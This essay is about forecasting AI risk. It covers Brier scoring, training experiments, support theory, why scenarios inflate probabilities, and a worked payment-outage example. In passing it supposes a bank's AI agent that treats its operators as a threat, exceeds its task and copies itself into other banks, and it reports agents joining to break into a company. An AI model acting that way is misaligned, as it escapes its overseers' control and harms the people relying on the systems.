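In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that one group ran during the tournament. The group randomly assigned almost 1,600 forecasters to 45 minutes of training in probability, 45 minutes of training in building scenarios, or no training. The probability training taught forecasters to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

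The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including those that did not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a major power cut this year, and so an 80% chance that none will. The score depends on the result:

No power cut: (0.20 − 0)² + (0.80 − 1)² = 0.08

Power cut: (0.20 − 1)² + (0.80 − 0)² = 1.28

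Lower scores are still better, but counting both outcomes doubles every score, so someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected result under this score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect an average score of 0.42. Saying 60% to get attention would worsen that to 0.60. Officials who repeated the cyber Pearl Harbor warning to win support for better security faced no such penalty.

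In the tournament's first year, probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did, and both were better than none. Among people working alone, forecasts from the first week of a question scored an average of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, where lower is more accurate. The gains are small, but the training took less than an hour. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Forecasters who could discuss their reasons with a team also did better than those who worked alone.

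These results have limited bearing on AI risk. Reference classes were only one part of the training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. The questions also stayed open for about 100 days on average and covered topics such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy.

Evidence about longer forecasts is much scarcer. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody could fully score them until 2022, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a draft of the study. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage even in the short term. Someone who forecasts AI risk for 2050 may have to wait just as long for a score.

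### Break a broad category into parts

Scoring forecasts comes too late to help someone who has forgotten a danger. Forecasters can catch the omission sooner by dividing a broad category, such as "harm from AI", into specific possibilities.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) introduced in *Support Theory*, explains why this changes people's estimates. It holds that people judge descriptions rather than events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

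support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

A list of outcomes that names only the film plot favors that plot, because spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support. Suppose a forecaster is predicting how AI will cause its first great disaster and compares "a machine takeover" with "something else", each with a support of 3. The forecaster gives the takeover a probability of 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If the forecaster then replaces "something else" with infrastructure errors, fraud and faulty medical advice, each with a support of 2, the takeover's probability falls to 3 ÷ 9, or 33%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about takeovers.

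*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found the same effect among doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more illnesses on their list, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

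A longer list can also change what people do. In another experiment, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned several more serious conditions, 32% did.

Unpacking has a known side effect, which is that the parts can add up to too much. Redelmeier and colleagues asked experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one outcome, and the averages were:

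- dying in the hospital: 14%
- surviving the hospital stay but dying within a year: 26%
- living between one and ten years: 55%
- living more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should total 100%, but they total 164%. When medical students considered only whether a patient would survive the hospital stay or die there, their average estimates for the two outcomes totaled 99%, so the inflation appears when people consider more than two outcomes. A researcher who asks about ten AI risks one at a time should expect the combined estimates to be too high.

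Redelmeier and colleagues advise people to compare possibilities described in similar detail. Following this advice, a forecaster would compare "a rogue trading agent bankrupts a bank" with "pricing software overcharges tenants" rather than with "other economic effects". The choice of examples also matters, because later experiments found that listing unusual ones can lower an estimate instead of raising it.

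### When scenarios add up to more than 100%

Tetlock saw the same inflation when he gave experts a scenario exercise. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, he asked some of them whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for that question added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided the future into many branches that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of hostility. The probabilities of the branches added up to 158% on average, Collins reports.

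The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, were usually his best forecasters. In this exercise they did worst, and the probabilities they gave the branches totaled 209%. Adjusting the numbers to total 100% afterwards did not restore their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs, experts who apply one big idea to everything. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book, calls the evidence for this loss of accuracy limited. It also notes that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more among experts than among less specialized forecasters, and more when the scenario involved change. AI specialists who write takeover stories meet both conditions.

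Scenarios can still be useful. The scenario training in the tournament improved accuracy a little, and it included a warning against probabilities that total more than 100%. A sensible precaution is to write down an estimate for the whole category before dividing it, and to check both figures if the parts add up to a very different total. Dividing the category may have reminded the forecaster of real dangers, or only made familiar ones more vivid.

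### Fiction as a tool

Some researchers want to write more disaster stories, as long as someone then estimates how likely the events are. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), scenarios help people imagine a future with no precedent but don't show how likely it is, while forecasts give probabilities only for events that somebody has already thought to ask about.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, combine the two for AI catastrophes. Their model is an existing American insurance exercise in which a government program sends insurers a story about an attack that never happened. In the example they quote, a car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The text gives the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, and insurers have to estimate what they would owe. Carpenter and colleagues propose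 a similar cycle for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, estimates its probability and cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any real disasters.
4. The agency combines the estimates into one figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle begins again.

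The method addresses the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. In the mathematical model, the expected yearly loss is an event's frequency multiplied by its average cost. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance and a cost of $50 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If an analyst who writes no scenarios notices only a quarter of this risk, they underestimate the loss by $750 million a year.

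Separating the writers from the underwriters is the most useful part of the proposal, because people who have just imagined a disaster in detail are poor judges of how likely it is. But the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about costs cancel out on average. Support theory and Tetlock's exercise suggest that their errors about probability would not, since people tend to overestimate the probability of events described in detail. Carpenter and colleagues do later consider overanxious estimates. A more basic problem is that a story precise enough to give a date and street corner has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters can estimate the cost of the attack it describes, but they need to estimate how often any attack of that kind would happen.

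Their paper opens with a remark by the novelist Frederik Pohl that good science fiction should "predict not the automobile but the traffic jam". A traffic jam is a harm that emerges from many small delays, and the model excludes such slow, continuous losses by design. Forecasters who used only this model could therefore become more thorough about sudden disasters without getting better at noticing diffuse ones.

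Agar and Vilaça, who warned about charismatic threats, propose "imagination insurance", which they compare to holiday insurance. Before setting a price, an insurer lists the ways a trip can go wrong, most of them dull, such as lost luggage or bad weather. A customer who has just seen a film about kidnapped tourists might pay too much for a team of mercenaries and forget to cover lost luggage. Agar and Vilaça want humanity to list the ways it could go extinct before deciding which threats deserve worry, and to collect ideas from far more kinds of people than Hollywood employs. In 2019, Agar saw people in Tonga discuss their future in a way that was entirely unfamiliar to him, and he wonders what disasters they would imagine that others wouldn't.

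Agar and Vilaça's proposal to draw on a wider range of storytellers addresses dangers that forecasters have overlooked. Reference classes cannot do this, because nobody looks for past cases of a danger they have not thought of. But Agar and Vilaça do not explain how to collect or judge the stories, and nobody has tested whether a wider range of storytellers produces better forecasts. They also ask only about extinction. Asking nurses, tenants or benefits clerks how AI could damage their own work and lives would be a better way to find diffuse and commercial harms.

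*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method from the research organization RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that tracks gradual change more closely. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one, and list early signs that a force is growing stronger. They turn those signs into forecasting questions with clear answers, then revise the scenarios as the forecasts change. For Christiano's story of gradual loss of control, one question might be how many large companies will let AI systems approve their own audits by 2028.

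### Six untested practices

Nobody has measured whether the following practices improve forecasts about AI. Each one responds to an error that researchers have documented, and most take only a few minutes.

Forecasters can restate a scenario without its characters. "Skynet wakes up and attacks us" becomes "military software takes an action that its operators did not intend and cannot reverse in time". The second version leaves out self-awareness and hatred, which the danger does not depend on. Researchers could give each version to a different group. If people gave the Skynet version a higher probability, the character would be inflating their estimates through the conjunction fallacy, in which detail makes a story seem more likely. However, removing characters loses important information when the risk involves an opponent, such as a thief, who can respond to new defenses in a way that a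 software fault cannot.

Forecasters can also multiply the probabilities of a story's steps. A story with five steps that each seem 70% likely feels probable, but 0.7⁵ is about 17%. However, each figure has to be the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI system that has already escaped its operators' control is probably capable enough to make the next step easier. If the first step is 70% likely and the later ones are 85%, 90%, 90% and 95% likely, the whole story is about 46% likely. A skeptic who forgets this can make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into enough steps. Multiplication also ignores other routes to the same result.

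A third practice is to pair each question about a single actor with one about a diffuse counterpart, covering the same place and period:

| Single actor or event | Diffuse counterpart |
|---|---|
| Will an AI agent steal at least $1 billion from one company in 2028? | How much will people lose in 2028 to frauds that use AI? |
| Will a forged video change the result of a national election by 2030? | What share of voters in 2030 will dismiss a genuine video as fake? |
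| Will a rogue AI system kill 1,000 people in one event by 2035? | How many deaths will mistaken medical advice from AI cause by 2035? |

Pairing a vivid question with a duller one helps keep the duller one from being crowded out, because the forecaster has to spend some time on it. Pairing also makes gaps in the data obvious. For example, an election authority announces who won, but someone has to pay for a survey to find out how many voters dismiss real videos as fake.

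Forecasters need to pay as much attention to total harm as to single events, because many forecasting questions exclude harm spread over separate occasions. If a billion people use a product that raises each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A disaster with a 10% chance each year of killing 5,000 people has an expected toll of 500 deaths a year, half as many. To measure the product's toll, researchers would have to compare death rates among similar people who do and don't use it.

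Every list of risks should also have an "other" category with its own probability. When AI safety researchers divided up the possible causes of an existential catastrophe in 2020, "other scenarios" received the highest median estimate. The Stanford doctors' answers suggest that people usually assign too little probability to unnamed possibilities. Forecasters can check whether they did so by counting how often the event that occurred was missing from their list. If it was missing in 30% of cases and they had given "other" 10%, they should raise that probability next time.

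Finally, institutions should record who predicted what, including the date, the probability, the reasons and the resolution criteria. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, which makes it hard to score, and that forecasters whose predictions fail often say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A written record is also more reliable than memory, since many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had. Tetlock and colleagues also propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on bets that put their reputations at stake. People who expect an AI takeover and people who expect gradual decline could each name developments that they think are likely by 2030 and the other side does not.

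### One risk worked through

The following example applies these methods to an attack on a country's payment system. Its numbers are all invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

In one film-like story, a bank's AI agent decides that its operators are a threat, copies itself into other banks, and stops all card payments in a country of 50 million adults. Forecasters could remove the characters and ask whether most card payments in the country will fail for at least 24 hours within five years, in an outage that would not have happened without AI.

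Suppose a forecaster finds ten years of records for 20 similar countries, and those 200 country-years contain four outages this long from any cause. That is a rate of 2% a year per country. If AI would be a necessary cause of a quarter of future outages, the yearly chance of one that depends on AI is 0.5%, and the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%.

Next comes the original story, one step at a time. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that banks grant agents enough access, a 20% chance that an agent with such access seriously exceeds its task, a 10% chance that it then reaches the other banks, and a 25% chance that staff fail to stop it within a day. The product is 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The forecaster then lists other routes at a similar level of detail:

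| Route to the outage | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task and spreads between banks | 0.3% |
| AI writes a faulty update that many banks install | 1.0% |
| Fraud filters at several banks block genuine payments at once | 0.8% |
| Criminals use AI to break in | 1.0% |
| Other | 0.5% |
| Total | 3.6% |

The total is higher than the 2.5% estimated from past outages. It may be too high, since unpacked lists often inflate estimates, but the 2.5% may also be too low because few banks used AI agents during those ten years. The forecaster has no strong reason to prefer either figure and settles on 3%. Fewer than one in ten of the outages would follow the original plot.

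The matching question about diffuse harm is how much people in the same country will lose over the same five years to AI-assisted payment fraud and to accounts that AI freezes by mistake. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs one adult in 200 an average of $1,000 a year, and mistaken freezes cost one in 100 an average of $100. The losses would be $250 million and $50 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total over five years. If an outage would cost $10 billion, a 3% chance of one has an expected cost of $300 million.

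On these numbers, the everyday harm is five times as large. The comparison depends heavily on the cost of an outage, though, and the two harms would be equal if an outage cost $50 billion. A government would also have reasons to prepare for an outage that don't show up in an average, because hospitals and food shops can cope with steady, low-level fraud more easily than with a day without payments.

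The forecaster should publish all these figures with a deadline and name the official statistics that will settle each question. If five years pass without an outage, the 3% forecast scores 0.0018, while a colleague's forecast of 20% scores 0.08. One result wouldn't settle who was right. Readers can check the fraud forecast every year, so they would learn much sooner from it whether the forecaster's assumptions were reasonable.

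### Correcting too far

A risk's resemblance to a film plot is not evidence for or against it, though forecasters who have learned to distrust films may start to count it as evidence against. Screenwriters choose plots that audiences will enjoy, and some dangerous things are also exciting. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined forces to break into another company, which would have sounded like a film plot a few years earlier.

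Automatically lowering estimates for film-like risks would also correct some people's estimates twice. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2020 had already lowered their estimates for a single superintelligence since entering the field. Lowering them further because of *The Terminator* would make sense only if there were evidence that the film still affected those estimates.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy offers little protection against the mistake of dismissing an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% per year. Someone who says 0% every year will have an average Brier score only 0.0002 worse than someone who correctly says 1%, and could win forecasting tournaments for decades while ignoring the catastrophe.

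Reference classes can fail in the same way. A technology might cause 10 deaths in a normal year but have a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. Its long-run average would be about 10,000 deaths a year. But 50 years of records would have a roughly 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no disaster, and a forecaster who relied on records without one would put the average at 10. When records are this limited, forecasters have to examine how the catastrophe would happen, as the takeover argument tries to do, and look for evidence on each step.
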